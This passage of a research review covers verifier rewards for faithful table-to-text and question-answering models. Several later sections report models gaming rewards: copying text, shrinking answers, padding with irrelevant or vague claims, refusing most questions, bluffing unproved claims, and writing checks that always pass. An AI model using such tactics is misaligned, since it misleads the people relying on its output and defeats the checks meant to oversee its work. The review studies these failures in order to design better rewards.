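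A model may be able to recognize a false example without the table. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026), a study of search systems, found that wrong answers written by language models contain telltale patterns, and that a system trained on them can learn the patterns instead of judging relevance. SCOPE's false texts have such patterns too. At α = 0.6, a setting that Duong and colleagues used for some datasets, the text about Governor Chamberlain begins with the word "Tags:", so a model can learn to make that text improbable without reading the table.

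One way to improve false examples is to include more kinds of error. In *SI-FACT* (2025), a language model writes three kinds of unfaithful answer to each question about a passage. One such answer adds an invented promise by Arnold Schwarzenegger to appear in *Terminator 3*. The correct example paraphrases the right answer so that the model doesn't simply favor the reference's wording.

*HIPPO* (2025) takes its false examples from the model's own mistakes on tables. The model answers questions and judges statements about a table presented as text, as an image, or as both. A script then pairs answers that match the known solution with answers that don't. The false examples can therefore include errors such as miscounts, which swapping names would not produce.

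*Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026) extends the contrast to the reasoning by training on correct and incorrect step-by-step derivations. It uses a variant of DPO that drops the comparison with the starting model and adds a term for imitating the correct derivation. A false derivation can include the wrong comparison as a separate step, so training penalizes the words where the reasoning fails as well as the resulting name or number.

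Both of these table methods depend on questions with known answers. But thousands of sentences could truthfully describe the golfers' table, and most would not resemble any reference, so checking whether the model's own sentence is true requires a verifier.

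## What have verifier rewards achieved when models write from tables and records?

Chen and colleagues' parser reward hardly helped on LogicNLG, but the parser was correct on only 60% of sentences. Five other studies, from 2018 to 2021, used policy gradients to train models with rewards for easier material, such as basketball statistics and Wikipedia infoboxes, where most claims repeat a cell. A higher reward score is weak evidence of faithfulness, because training optimizes that score directly. A gain on another measure would be much better evidence if human judges confirmed it and coverage and fluency did not fall.

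### Facts that match the game data

Nie, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Consistency Verification into Neural Data-to-Document Generation*, trained a recurrent network on RotoWire, first with maximum likelihood and then with a reward based on relation extraction. When the network writes a summary, rules find pairs of a name and a number, such as "Oladipo" and "24", and a classifier decides which statistic the number refers to. A program can then look up the resulting triple, (Oladipo, points, 24). On human-written summaries, the extractor had a precision of 94.7% and a recall of 75.3%.

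Each triple earns two separate rewards. The fidelity reward depends on whether the triple is in the game's data. The content reward depends on whether the reference summary contains it too, which favors facts that a sports reporter thought worth mentioning. Both follow the same formula:

reward = 1.5 × (m − 2/3)

Here m is 1 if the triple has a match and 0 if it doesn't, so a match adds 0.5 to the reward and a mismatch subtracts 1. (For the content reward, Nie and colleagues also subtract the average.) If the model has a probability q of getting a number right, its expected fidelity reward is 1.5q − 1, which is positive only when q is above 2/3. The reward therefore encourages the model to leave out a number it would probably get wrong. Maximum-likelihood training doesn't encourage this if the references always include a number.

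The reward goes to the words in the name and the number, but the mistake may be in another word. In "Oladipo had 24 rebounds", the 24 comes from the right row, but "rebounds" should be "points". Gaussian smoothing therefore gives part of the reward to nearby words, weighted by a bell curve. With the variance of 1 that Nie and colleagues chose, a word next to the number gets about 61% as much reward as the number, and a word two places away gets about 14%.

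They also tried a much weaker extractor, with a precision of 46.0% and a recall of 32.2%. These are the results on the test set:

| Training | Facts that match the data | Matching facts per summary | Facts shared with the reference, precision / recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 75.4% | 22.2 | 28.9 / 47.0 | 14.2 |
| Fidelity reward | 77.6% | 22.6 | 29.7 / 47.5 | 15.1 |
| Content reward | 76.2% | 19.5 | 31.5 / 43.9 | 14.8 |
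| Both rewards | 81.1% | 22.2 | 31.3 / 47.0 | 15.4 |
| Fidelity reward, weak extractor | 73.6% | 16.3 | 30.4 / 36.9 | 14.6 |
| Both rewards, weak extractor | 77.8% | 22.7 | 29.8 / 47.6 | 14.9 |

With both rewards and the better extractor, the number of matching facts stayed the same while their share rose, so unsupported facts fell from about 7 to about 5 per summary without the model writing less. BLEU, which was not part of the reward, rose by 1.2 points. However, the share of matching facts was measured with the same type of extractor as the reward, and no human judges checked the summaries.

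The fidelity reward made results worse when it relied on the weak extractor. An extractor that gets more than half of its triples wrong penalizes many correct numbers, and a model can avoid those penalties by stating fewer facts. It is less clear why combining the two rewards still helped when neither helped alone with this extractor.

Even a good extractor misses some claims. Both before and after reward training, the model wrote that Orlando had won several games in a row, which is not in the game data. The extractor has no triple for a winning streak, so the claim does not lower the reward.

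### PARENT as a reward

WikiBio's tables vary too much for a reliable extractor. A year before their method with three decoders, Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues (2020), in *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning to Correct Pathological Behaviors in Data-to-Text Generation*, used PARENT instead, which compares the words of a text with both the table and the reference. For each table, the model writes one text by random sampling and another by greedy decoding. The update is then

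[PARENT(sampled text) − PARENT(greedy text)] × ∇ log p(sampled text|T)

The greedy text's score serves as a baseline, which is subtracted from the reward of each sampled text. Subtracting the same amount from every possible text's reward makes individual updates much less noisy. It leaves the average update unchanged because the probabilities always sum to 1, so the equal changes cancel out. Suppose two sampled texts about a table score 0.78 and 0.82 and the greedy text scores 0.80. Without the baseline, training would make both texts more probable by almost the same amount, and the small preference for the better one would emerge only over many samples. With the baseline, the rewards are −0.02 and +0.02, so training makes the worse text less probable and the better one more probable. The baseline also adjusts for difficulty, since tables with faithful references tend to produce high scores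 whatever the model does.

Rebuffel and colleagues gave this reward a weight of 0.9 in the training objective and maximum likelihood a weight of 0.1. They first tried 0.9987, a value from research on summarization. With that weight, the PARENT score rose much further, but fluency dropped drastically and BLEU was less than half that of earlier models.

The experiments included two kinds of network. In the table, precision falls when a text contains unsupported claims, and recall falls when it omits content. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

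| Model and dataset | Precision | Recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, WikiBio | 78.7 → 80.0* | 45.2 → 46.6* | 42.8 → 44.2* |
| Transformer, WikiBio | 80.0 → 80.4 | 44.3 → 45.8* | 41.1 → 42.4 |
| Recurrent, WebNLG | 73.2 → 74.5 | 69.9 → 70.7* | 54.9 → 63.2* |
| Transformer, WebNLG | 75.2 → 75.1 | 64.2 → 66.7* | 53.5 → 57.1* |

Rebuffel and colleagues conclude that the reward reduces both unsupported claims and omissions. The evidence is stronger for omissions, because recall improved significantly in all four comparisons and precision in only one. This difference may arise partly because PARENT gives full credit for any wording in the reference, so a model that names Dahlquist's band correctly from memory is not penalized. BLEU is a poor independent check on these results because it also rewards overlap with the reference.

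Reward training made the model more precise without shortening its output. On WikiBio, the recurrent network's average sentence length rose from 19.2 to 19.8 words. Before reward training, its precision was about a point lower for texts of more than 30 words than for shorter ones. Afterwards there was no difference.

Human annotators judged 72.6% of the reward-trained network's WikiBio texts factual, compared with 32.1% of the references. They rated 94% of its texts fluent or mostly fluent. But they did not rate the same network without the reward, so these figures don't show how much the reward contributed.

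### Rewards for covering and choosing content

The annotators also rated a system from *Towards Comprehensive Description Generation from Factual Attribute-value Tables* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2019). Its reward is 40% "information richness" and 60% BLEU. Richness is the share of the table's content that the text mentions, with more weight on rare words and attributes that few tables have. For example, "Rajendra Singh is an Indian water conservationist" scores low because it leaves out his birthplace and organization.

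Adding an unsupported claim doesn't lower a text's richness, so this reward encourages coverage more than faithfulness. On WikiBio, it raised richness from 28.2 to 35.8 and BLEU from 43.5 to 45.2, but the reward included both metrics. Three human judges ranked the full system ahead of a standard model on fluency, coverage and correctness. That system also had a new attention mechanism that pushes the model to attend to neglected parts of the table, so the ranking doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

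The later comparison, by Rebuffel and colleagues, was less favorable to the richness system. Annotators judged 58.3% of its texts factual, against 72.6% for the PARENT-trained network, although the richness system covered slightly more of the table. Its PARENT precision was 76.1, lower than even the 78.7 of their ordinary recurrent network.

*Enhancing Content Planning for Table-to-Text Generation with Data Understanding and Verification* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2020) introduces CP-DUV, which applies rewards before any text is generated. One network selects and orders records, and another writes a summary from this plan. Five rewards compare the plan with one extracted from the reporter's reference summary, covering the choice of players and teams, the choice of individual statistics, and the order. The "verification" therefore checks whether the plan resembles the reporter's, since every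 record in it already comes from the table.

The rewards improved the selection of facts more than faithfulness to the data. On RotoWire, they raised the share of summary facts that also appeared in the reference from 38.2% to 40.7%. The share of facts that matched the data fell slightly, from 88.1% to 87.5%, and the number of matching facts fell from 29.4 to 26.9 per summary. On a baseball dataset, the share that matched the data rose by one percentage point.

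Human annotators counted 3.6 contradictions per basketball summary from CP-DUV, compared with 6.4 from the system it builds on. But CP-DUV also stated fewer supported facts, 30.7 instead of 40.6, so the share of checked facts that were wrong fell only from about 14% to 11%. Most of that improvement probably came from CP-DUV's other new component, which pretrains the network to rank numbers by size. On its own, that component raised the share of matching facts by three points. On baseball, CP-DUV had slightly more contradictions than the older system, but the difference was not significant.

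### Learning the weights of several rewards

If no single reward covers everything, a model can train on several at once, but someone has to decide how much each should count. In *How Helpful is Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Table-to-Text Generation?*, Ghosh, Qi and colleagues (2021) tried to learn the weights from human-written texts. They used five components:

- recall, the share of the table's values that the text mentions
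- reconstruction, which tests whether a question-answering model can recover facts such as the birthplace from the text
- repetition, the share of three-word sequences that are unique
- fluency, based on GPT-2's perplexity
- BLEU

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behavior that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with examples of good behavior and looks for a reward that would explain them. The version here assumes that the probability of a human-written description is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Raising the likelihood of the human texts then gives a simple rule for each weight:

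change in weight ∝ (average score of human texts) − (weighted average score of the model's texts)

A reward component gains weight as long as human texts score higher on it than generated texts. Training alternates between updating the weights and training the generator on the new reward.

The data were 4,623 Wikipedia tables with descriptions, filtered so that every description mentioned all of its table's values. On the 462 test examples, learning the weights made almost no difference:

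| Training | BLEU | ROUGE | Table values mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 23.8 | 42.1 | 82% |
| BLEU reward only | 28.0 | 43.8 | 87% |
| Five rewards, equal weights | 28.2 | 43.2 | 89% |
| Five rewards, learned weights | 28.4 | 43.2 | 89% |

Ghosh and colleagues ranked the models by the harmonic mean of BLEU and ROUGE. The best version with learned weights scored 34.4, and the best with fixed weights scored 34.2. A BLEU reward alone produced most of the gain over likelihood training.

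The weights never settled, and BLEU ended up with 65% of the total weight. A human description compared with itself gets a perfect BLEU score, while the model's texts score about 0.28, so the gap stays large however well the model writes. Recall gains weight much more slowly because human texts score 1 and the model's score about 0.89. Scaling down the human texts' BLEU score balanced the weights better but barely changed the results.

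Ghosh and colleagues tested whether learned weights help on unfamiliar tables. They dropped BLEU, trained on one category of people and tested on another. Of the six pairs they report, learned weights did better in three and worse in three. For example, the score rose from 28.5 to 31.2 when training on law and testing on academia, but fell from 24.4 to 22.3 when training on sports and testing on academia.

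None of the five components directly penalizes unsupported claims, and the models kept making them. The table for the hockey player William Duval lists his death in 1905 and mentions no league. The model with all five learned weights wrote that he played eleven seasons in the National Hockey League, which did not exist until 1917.

### What improved besides the reward

| Study and reward | Measures outside the reward | Human judges | Coverage | Fluency |
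|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2018: extracted facts | BLEU up 1.2 | None | Same number of matching facts | Not measured |
| Liu and colleagues, 2019: richness and BLEU | ROUGE up 1.0 | Ranked it more correct, but attention also changed | Up | Ranked better, with the same caveat |
| Rebuffel and colleagues, 2020: PARENT | BLEU up 1.3 to 8.3, but it overlaps with PARENT | Did not rate the model without the reward | Recall up 0.8 to 2.6 | 94% fluent, with no comparison; collapsed at a higher reward weight |
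| Gong and colleagues, 2020: content plan | Facts matching the data down 0.6 (basketball), up 1.0 (baseball) | Fewer contradictions in basketball only, but number training also changed | Fewer facts in basketball | No separate test of the reward |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 2021: five components | ROUGE up about 1 | None | Up | GPT-2 score better, but part of the reward |

No study had people compare the same model with and without the reward while keeping everything else the same. The evidence for these rewards therefore comes from automatic scores, most of which measure similarity to the reference. This is a particular problem on WikiBio, where references often include facts missing from the table. Rewarding a model for matching those references partly restores the incentive to reproduce such facts that maximum-likelihood training creates. Nie and colleagues' fidelity reward is the exception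 because it depends only on the input data. Used alone, it raised the share of matching facts by 2.2 points.

### Since 2025: mostly short answers

Rewards based on references suit current models even less. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-5-mini's text states the same facts as the knowledge graph and the references but shares few words with any reference. A BLEU reward would train the model to change wording that was already correct.

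Much better verifiers now exist, but little published work from 2025 and 2026 uses them to reward descriptive text about tables or knowledge graphs. *RSAT*, the system that cites table cells as evidence, comes close. In its review of related work, *XQDT* (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026) lists only two papers from 2025 under preference- or reward-based training for data-to-text generation and structured prediction. In the survey by Trigg and Hougen, most methods for logical text use logical forms, pretraining or pipelines. One method uses a verifier to filter training data. GPT-4o labels some reasoning examples as correct or incorrect, a smaller classifier learns from the labels, and the generator trains only on examples that the classifier accepts. The filtering raised SP-Acc by 1.4 points and NLI-Acc by 0.7.

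*Zephyrus-R1* (2026) uses rewards to train an agent that examines atmospheric data with software tools and then writes a long weather report. For part of the reward, a language model splits the generated report and a reference report into single claims and labels each claim as supported, refuted or neutral according to the other report. The system rejects any report submitted before the agent has made a minimum number of successful tool calls, since a model could otherwise write a plausible forecast without looking at the data. This doesn't guarantee that the agent reports the data correctly, and the claim check relies on the reference, so a true observation that the reference neither mentions nor implies can't count as supported.

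Most recent reinforcement learning on tables concerns questions with short answers, which a program can compare with a known solution. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) gives this as its reason for training on short questions, even though it also aims to improve longer answers. In *ReasonTabQA* (2026), the model answers by writing Python code, and the main reward has four levels:

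| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No code | 0 |
| Code that fails to run | 0.5 |
| Code that runs but gives a wrong answer | 1 |
| Code that gives the right answer | 3 |

The intermediate levels give a model something to learn from before it can answer correctly. *Mixture-of-Minds* (2025) similarly gives partial credit for code that runs and for using the right table operations. *MERIT* (2026), which answers questions about images of tables, gives separate rewards for the cited cells, the calculation, the answer and the format. If the solution uses three cells and the model cites those three plus one other, the reward for cited cells is 2 × 3 / (4 + 3) = 0.86. Each of these rewards needs a reference solution, but an open-ended description has no single correct one.

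When Duong and colleagues designed SCOPE, they thought it would be ideal to collect the fine-tuned model's own unfaithful texts. They judged that detecting those texts automatically was too difficult, so they created synthetic ones instead.

The verifier in XQDT could make such detection easier for knowledge graphs. It labels each triple as correct, incorrect, omitted or extra, and calculates precision and recall from the counts. In one example, a text about Marie Curie gets three triples right, gives the wrong birthplace, omits her death and adds two facts. Its precision is 3/6 and its recall 3/5, so a reward could treat unsupported claims and omissions separately. On manufactured errors in WebNLG, the version with the best average had an F-score of about 97% for both incorrect and omitted triples but only 81% for extra ones. Additions are harder because the verifier has to reconstruct a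 triple that is not in the graph. Additions were also GPT-4.1's main problem in phone descriptions, so a reward from this verifier might be least reliable for the main type of error some models make. So far, Efimov-Zhang and colleagues have used its labels as feedback for correcting texts, not as a reward.

A reward for counts and comparisons could come from running code. *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data* (2025) found that code execution markedly improved the checking of individual reasoning steps in table questions, although some programs retrieved a whole table when the claim depended on a few cells. Such a reward could be based on the Python checks in Stat-to-Text, but Eida and colleagues use them only for evaluation, and each model writes the checks for its own statements. If those checks determined the reward, a model could earn it by writing functions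 that always return "true", so a separate model that is not being trained would have to write them.

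## What do verifier rewards do for large language models?

Most of the evidence on verifier rewards for large language models comes from question answering, where a verifier compares answers with documents that the model received or a search returned. The training methods also work for tables, since they need only a score for each text, and the score creates the same incentives. The size of the improvements is less likely to carry over, because a search may miss the page that settles a claim, whereas a table is the only source the verifier needs to check. Several of these studies also measure whether claims are true in the world, so they accept correct additions that would count as unsupported in a description of a table.

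### How GRPO compares a group of answers

Most of the newer studies use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a verifier gives each one a reward. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes every token of an answer more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. GRPO uses the group average as the baseline, so it doesn't need the second network that some older methods train to predict rewards. Clipping limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting version.

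Suppose a model writes four sentences about the medal table. The reward could be the share of supported claims, or it could be 1 for a sentence without errors and 0 for any other:

| Sentence | Share supported | Advantage | All or nothing | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada won 3 gold medals. | 1 | +0.90 | 1 | +1 |
| Canada won 3 gold medals, one more than Mexico. | 1 | +0.90 | 1 | +1 |
| Canada won 3 gold medals and Mexico won 3. | 0.5 | −0.30 | 0 | −1 |
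| Mexico won 3 gold medals. | 0 | −1.51 | 0 | −1 |

The first two sentences receive the same reward, so training does not favor attempting the comparison. In the third sentence, the true claim about Canada becomes less probable along with the false one about Mexico, because all the tokens share one advantage. If all four sentences had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

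### One reward per statement or one per answer

RLFH, an older method that uses a different reinforcement learning algorithm, avoids this sharing by rewarding each statement separately. In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), a model splits its own answer into single statements and compares them with Wikipedia. It labels each statement on a five-step scale from correct to wrong and rates how informative it is from 1 to 5. Correct statements receive a reward and wrong or unverifiable ones a penalty, and both are larger for more informative statements. A program then finds the token where each statement ends in the answer and assigns the reward or penalty to it.

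A second reward encourages informative sentences, so that the model doesn't learn to include very little information. It grows with the logarithm of a sentence's total informativeness, so it penalizes empty sentences heavily but adds only a little for one more detail in a sentence that already has many.

On questions from HotpotQA, training with RLFH raised Llama 3.1 8B's correct statements per answer from 4.6 to 6.2 and lowered its incorrect ones from 2.4 to 2.1. On biographies, the share of correct statements rose from 48.7% to 55.8%, but the model's response rate fell from 84% to 79%. Qwen2.5 7B's response rate fell further, from 73% to 59%. RLFH discards sentences that contain no factual statement, and a refusal usually contains none, so the reward for informative sentences may not have discouraged refusals.

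Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, instead gave one reward for the whole answer. Their verifier, a 32-billion-parameter model, reads the answer alongside passages from web pages. It returns 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none. They compared this "binary retrieval-augmented reward" with VeriScore, which splits the answer into claims and calculates the share that the evidence supports. These are the results for Qwen3 8B:

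| Measure | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval (overall quality, judged by a model) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten tests of other skills | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model responded "I don't know" 55% of the time. When it did answer, it was right 40% of the time, up from 22%.

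The binary reward strongly favors short texts. If an answer has a probability Q of being free of errors, adding an independent claim that is right with probability q lowers this to Q × q. Any uncertain claim therefore lowers the expected reward. With a reward for the share of supported claims, an extra claim lowers the expected score only if it is less likely to be right than the average claim in the text. Under the binary reward, only the KL penalty preserves detail, by keeping the model close to its original, longer answers. When Chen, Asai and colleagues compared penalties, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers with a KL weight of 0.001, and a weight of 0.003 prevented this.

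The reward would need two changes for tables. It penalizes contradictions but not additions, which are the main problem in GPT-4.1's phone descriptions, so the verifier would have to require support for every claim. The model would also learn little from long texts. If each claim is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 12% of texts with 20 claims contain no errors. In about 35% of groups of eight such texts, all eight would contain an error and earn zero. Rewarding each paragraph or sentence separately would reduce this second problem.

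### Rewarding the steps toward an answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reward for the answer alone leaves that reasoning unchecked. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, studied small models that answer questions about a passage. For one of them, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the passage supported 67% of the answers. But it supported every sentence of the reasoning in only 6% of cases, or 39% when counting only the sentences that mattered most to the answer.

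Training this model with GRPO and a reward for correct answers made more of its answers faithful, but its reasoning was fully faithful in fewer cases. When the answer is right, this reward reinforces every sentence before it, including false ones. With Qwen3 1.7B, even the share of faithful answers fell, from 90.1% to 81.8% averaged over five datasets, while the score for matching the correct answer barely changed (69.3 to 69.9).

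FaithRL uses a small hallucination detector to check each sentence of the reasoning against the passage. If the final answer is right, each supported sentence gets 1 and each unsupported sentence gets −1. If the answer is wrong, all of the reasoning gets −1. The method also cuts the reasoning off just before the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue from there, which gives GRPO two continuations of the same beginning to compare.

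In the 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning for correct answers, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. A model other than the training verifier judged the sentences, which makes the result more convincing. The average share of faithful answers across the five datasets rose from 66.2% to 79.8%, compared with 77.3% for answer-only GRPO. Without the second continuations it was only 67.2%, so the sentence rewards alone contributed little to faithfulness.

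*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a different method with the same name. It uses questions annotated with the documents needed to answer them, and a step counts as faithful only if it relies on those documents. When an answer has a positive advantage, training makes only its faithful steps more probable. When the advantage is negative, training makes only the unfaithful steps less probable, so the model doesn't unlearn sound reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. Nie, Deng and colleagues' method also penalizes the sound steps in such answers.

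During training, the share of faithful reasoning steps in Qwen2.5 7B rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. Ordinary GRPO produced no meaningful improvement or clear decline, so the damage that Nie, Deng and colleagues observed may depend on the size of the model or the task.

Gui and colleagues also set the reward for the final answer according to how well the model did before training. If the starting model is right at a rate x and wrong at a rate y, a correct answer earns y, a wrong one costs x, and an unnecessary refusal earns 0. Answering with a probability q of being right has a positive expected reward when

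q × y − (1 − q) × x > 0, or q > x / (x + y)

The model should answer only if its chance of being right is higher than the starting model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5 7B started with 59.2% right and 16.3% wrong, which puts the threshold at 78%. Averaged over three benchmarks, the full method gave wrong answers 7.3% of the time, compared with 14.4% for GRPO, and was right almost as often (82.4% against 82.8%).

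VERITAS, introduced in *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025), applies the idea to a system that alternates between reasoning and searching and already earns a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. VERITAS adds a reward, weighted at 0.05, for reasoning that properly uses the text just retrieved. A 14-billion-parameter model judges the reasoning, and it agreed with a human annotator on 91 of 100 examples.

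| Training | Correct answers | Reasoning faithful to retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Faithfulness reward from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |
| Faithfulness reward phased in after one pass through the data | 44.7% | 69.7% |

Zhou and colleagues describe the second row as reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the reward is meant to encourage. The numbers look more like an ordinary trade-off, since the model in that row was as accurate as the original. But the same model provided both the reward and the faithfulness scores, so some of the improvement in both versions may reflect that scoring model's particular mistakes.

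Step rewards should suit tables well because a logical form already specifies the cells and operations a sentence depends on, which is the kind of evidence list Gui and colleagues' method requires. A program could also check each arithmetic step exactly.

### Better scores from copying, shortening and refusing

A model can earn a high faithfulness reward without getting better at writing faithful text. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, with the share of supported sentences as the reward. Copied sentences are nearly always supported. On one dataset, human annotators labeled 1.9% of them unsupported, compared with 12.2% of the sentences the models wrote themselves. At those rates, increasing the share of copied sentences from 40% to 70% raises the reward by about 3 percentage points, even if the model's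 own writing is as unreliable as before.

They trained Qwen3.5 9B in several ways. A sentence is "empty" if the question alone supports it, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. All figures except the word counts are percentages.

| Measure | Before training | Plain GRPO | With KL penalty | With copying penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 87.1 | 98.9 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
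| Text copied | 38.8 | 72.8 | 39.2 | 11.8 |
| Words per answer | 73.5 | 13.7 | 60.0 | 36.9 |
| Empty sentences | 21.5 | 18.1 | 28.5 | 67.4 |
| Refusals | 6.1 | 0.0 | 14.7 | 64.5 |
| Correct answers included | 45.5 | 27.6 | 41.8 | 20.2 |

Plain GRPO raised the reward to nearly perfect, but the answers shrank to 14 words and became much less useful. The KL penalty stopped the increase in copying, but refusals more than doubled. With a penalty on copying, the model refused most questions.

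Pham and colleagues then introduced Authored-Sentence Credit, which rewards a sentence only if the model wrote it itself, the passages support it and the question alone does not. GRPO compares each sentence with all the other sentences in the group, so an empty sentence no longer benefits from the good sentences around it. Across four models and five datasets, the method cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by a median of 46%. The models did not copy more, refuse more or write shorter answers. Even so, two language-model judges rated the whole answers only about as good as those of the untrained models.

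Copying is less of a problem with tables, since a reader usually wants "3" to appear as "3", but empty sentences are more of a concern. "Canada took part in the tournament" follows from the title and the row labels, so it would earn a reward without reporting any results. A verifier could catch such sentences by checking whether the table still supports them once its numbers are removed.

### Padding and vague claims

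Other rewards push models toward longer answers. FactGRPO's reward includes the term S/(1 + T), where T is the number of claims in the answer and S is the number that evidence supports. An answer with one supported claim and no others gets 0.5, while an answer with ten claims, all supported, gets 0.91. The term doesn't depend on whether the claims are relevant. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained a model this way and found that 36% of its biographies contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the request.

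Amatya and colleagues also retrained the same Llama model with four other methods. On a common set of tests, they found no general advantage over the version without retraining. The comparison is inconclusive for FactGRPO because their original run used only a tenth of the published amount of training. The tests were also easy to exploit. When the team discarded irrelevant claims, measured precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that wrote long answers.

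A model can also earn reward safely by making vague claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that their VeriScore-trained model wrote general statements that were trivially true instead of informative details, and they suggest that this is why it did worse on AlpacaEval. When they rewarded the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, the model wrote correct but less relevant statements.

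A fixed penalty for each claim discourages guesses. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) subtract 0.6 per claim, so a correct claim earns 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6. Adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be correct, a threshold close to the two-thirds in the early reward for basketball summaries. A correct but irrelevant claim would still earn 0.4, so the whole text gets −1 if its claims fail a relevance test or are too vague to verify.

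The full method raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 45.7% to 65.9%. The factuality reward contributed little of this gain. Most of it came from an earlier stage that taught the model to state its confidence in each claim more accurately, which raised accuracy from 49.2% to 64.7%. On a separate benchmark that lists the facts an answer should contain, the trained model covered about as many as the original model.

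### Errors that the checker overlooks

Padding becomes harmful when the verifier is too lenient. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) weakened an exact verifier in seven ways and trained a model against each version. The exact verifier scored every output but did not influence training. One weakened verifier tested only for sufficiency, and the model learned to pad its output to raise its reward. The reward reached 0.940 while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667 on 96 new cases.

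Judged by the reward alone, this would have looked like success. But an audit of the verifier before training and a short trial run to see how often the reward hit its maximum together predicted the kind of failure that followed. Such an audit is especially easy with tables, because one can change a cell so that a true sentence becomes false, then count how often the verifier still accepts the sentence.

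Audits can reveal large gaps even in official verifiers. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites an audit in which a mathematics benchmark's verifiers accepted all 127 invalid solutions that the auditors tried. It also cites an experiment in which making half of the training verifiers too permissive lowered a model's true performance by 7 points. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a deliberately simple task in which a model has to replace every digit in a string, but the verifier checks only the last pair. The model can therefore earn the full reward by copying a hint that gets only that pair right.

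People also miss some kinds of errors. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a variant of GRPO to train models that take both images and text, rewarding correct answers. Ten people then looked at 100 false image descriptions from one of the models before this training and 100 from after it. They recognized 70% of the original model's errors but only 60% of those that remained after training.

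With 100 sentences per model, a difference of that size could be due to chance. Even if it is real, the model may not have learned to hide its errors. Training reduced wrong answers by 58% on questions about errors that people easily notice, but by only 36% on questions about errors they tend to miss, so subtle errors made up a larger share of those that remained.

Pang and colleagues increased the penalty for wrong answers to questions people had found hard. For example, a question that only 40% of people had answered correctly had a weight of 0.6. An automatic control adjusted the whole penalty to keep the weighted error rate near a target. Accuracy on the harder questions rose from 56.8% to 65.1%, and people recognized 77.2% of the remaining false descriptions. A wrong total over forty rows of a table is much harder to notice than a miscopied cell, so a similar weighting could give more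 weight to claims that depend on many cells.

### How much should a risky claim earn?

Several of these problems arise when a safe claim earns the same reward as a difficult one. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) works out when this teaches a model to bluff. In its main task, a model receives facts and rules and decides whether a goal follows from them, which is closer to reading a table than most tasks in this research are. If the goal doesn't follow, the model can say so and list everything that does, which a checker confirms. It can instead claim that the goal follows without giving a valid proof. The experiment deliberately gives this unproved claim a fixed reward b, to imitate situations where no test can expose a false claim.

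Suppose the honest answer pays r if the list is right, which happens with probability p. The bluff always pays b. Honesty has the higher expected reward when

p × r / b > 1

One model's lists were right 77% of the time, so the reward for the honest answer had to be at least 1.3 times the reward for the bluff. This threshold applies when training subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With the division, the threshold for this model would be equal rewards. Across seven combinations of task and model, no run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing most of the time.

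Some runs slightly below the threshold also recovered. With the ratio at 0.95, the share of honest answers fell as low as 6% in one of four runs, but after 160 steps it was between 68% and 85% in all four. Practice had raised the success rate to about 86%, which made honesty the better choice. When Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with random rewards of the same average size, every run at this ratio collapsed into bluffing. The collapsed models could still tell goals that followed from goals that didn't, since a simple classifier trained on the original model's internal activations still separated the two.

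The same calculation applies to "I don't know". If a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ, answering is worthwhile only when λ is below p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. A model that is right 70% of the time should stop answering once the penalty exceeds about 2.3. In the experiment, a model kept answering at a penalty of about 3 but stopped at about 9. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues retrained, gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so the model should decline whenever its chance of being right is below two thirds. Several of their runs ended with the model refusing nearly everything.

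Copying a number is a safe, honest way to describe a table. If a model gets comparisons right 77% of the time, the reward for a correct comparison would have to be about 1.3 times the reward for a copied number before training favored attempting comparisons.

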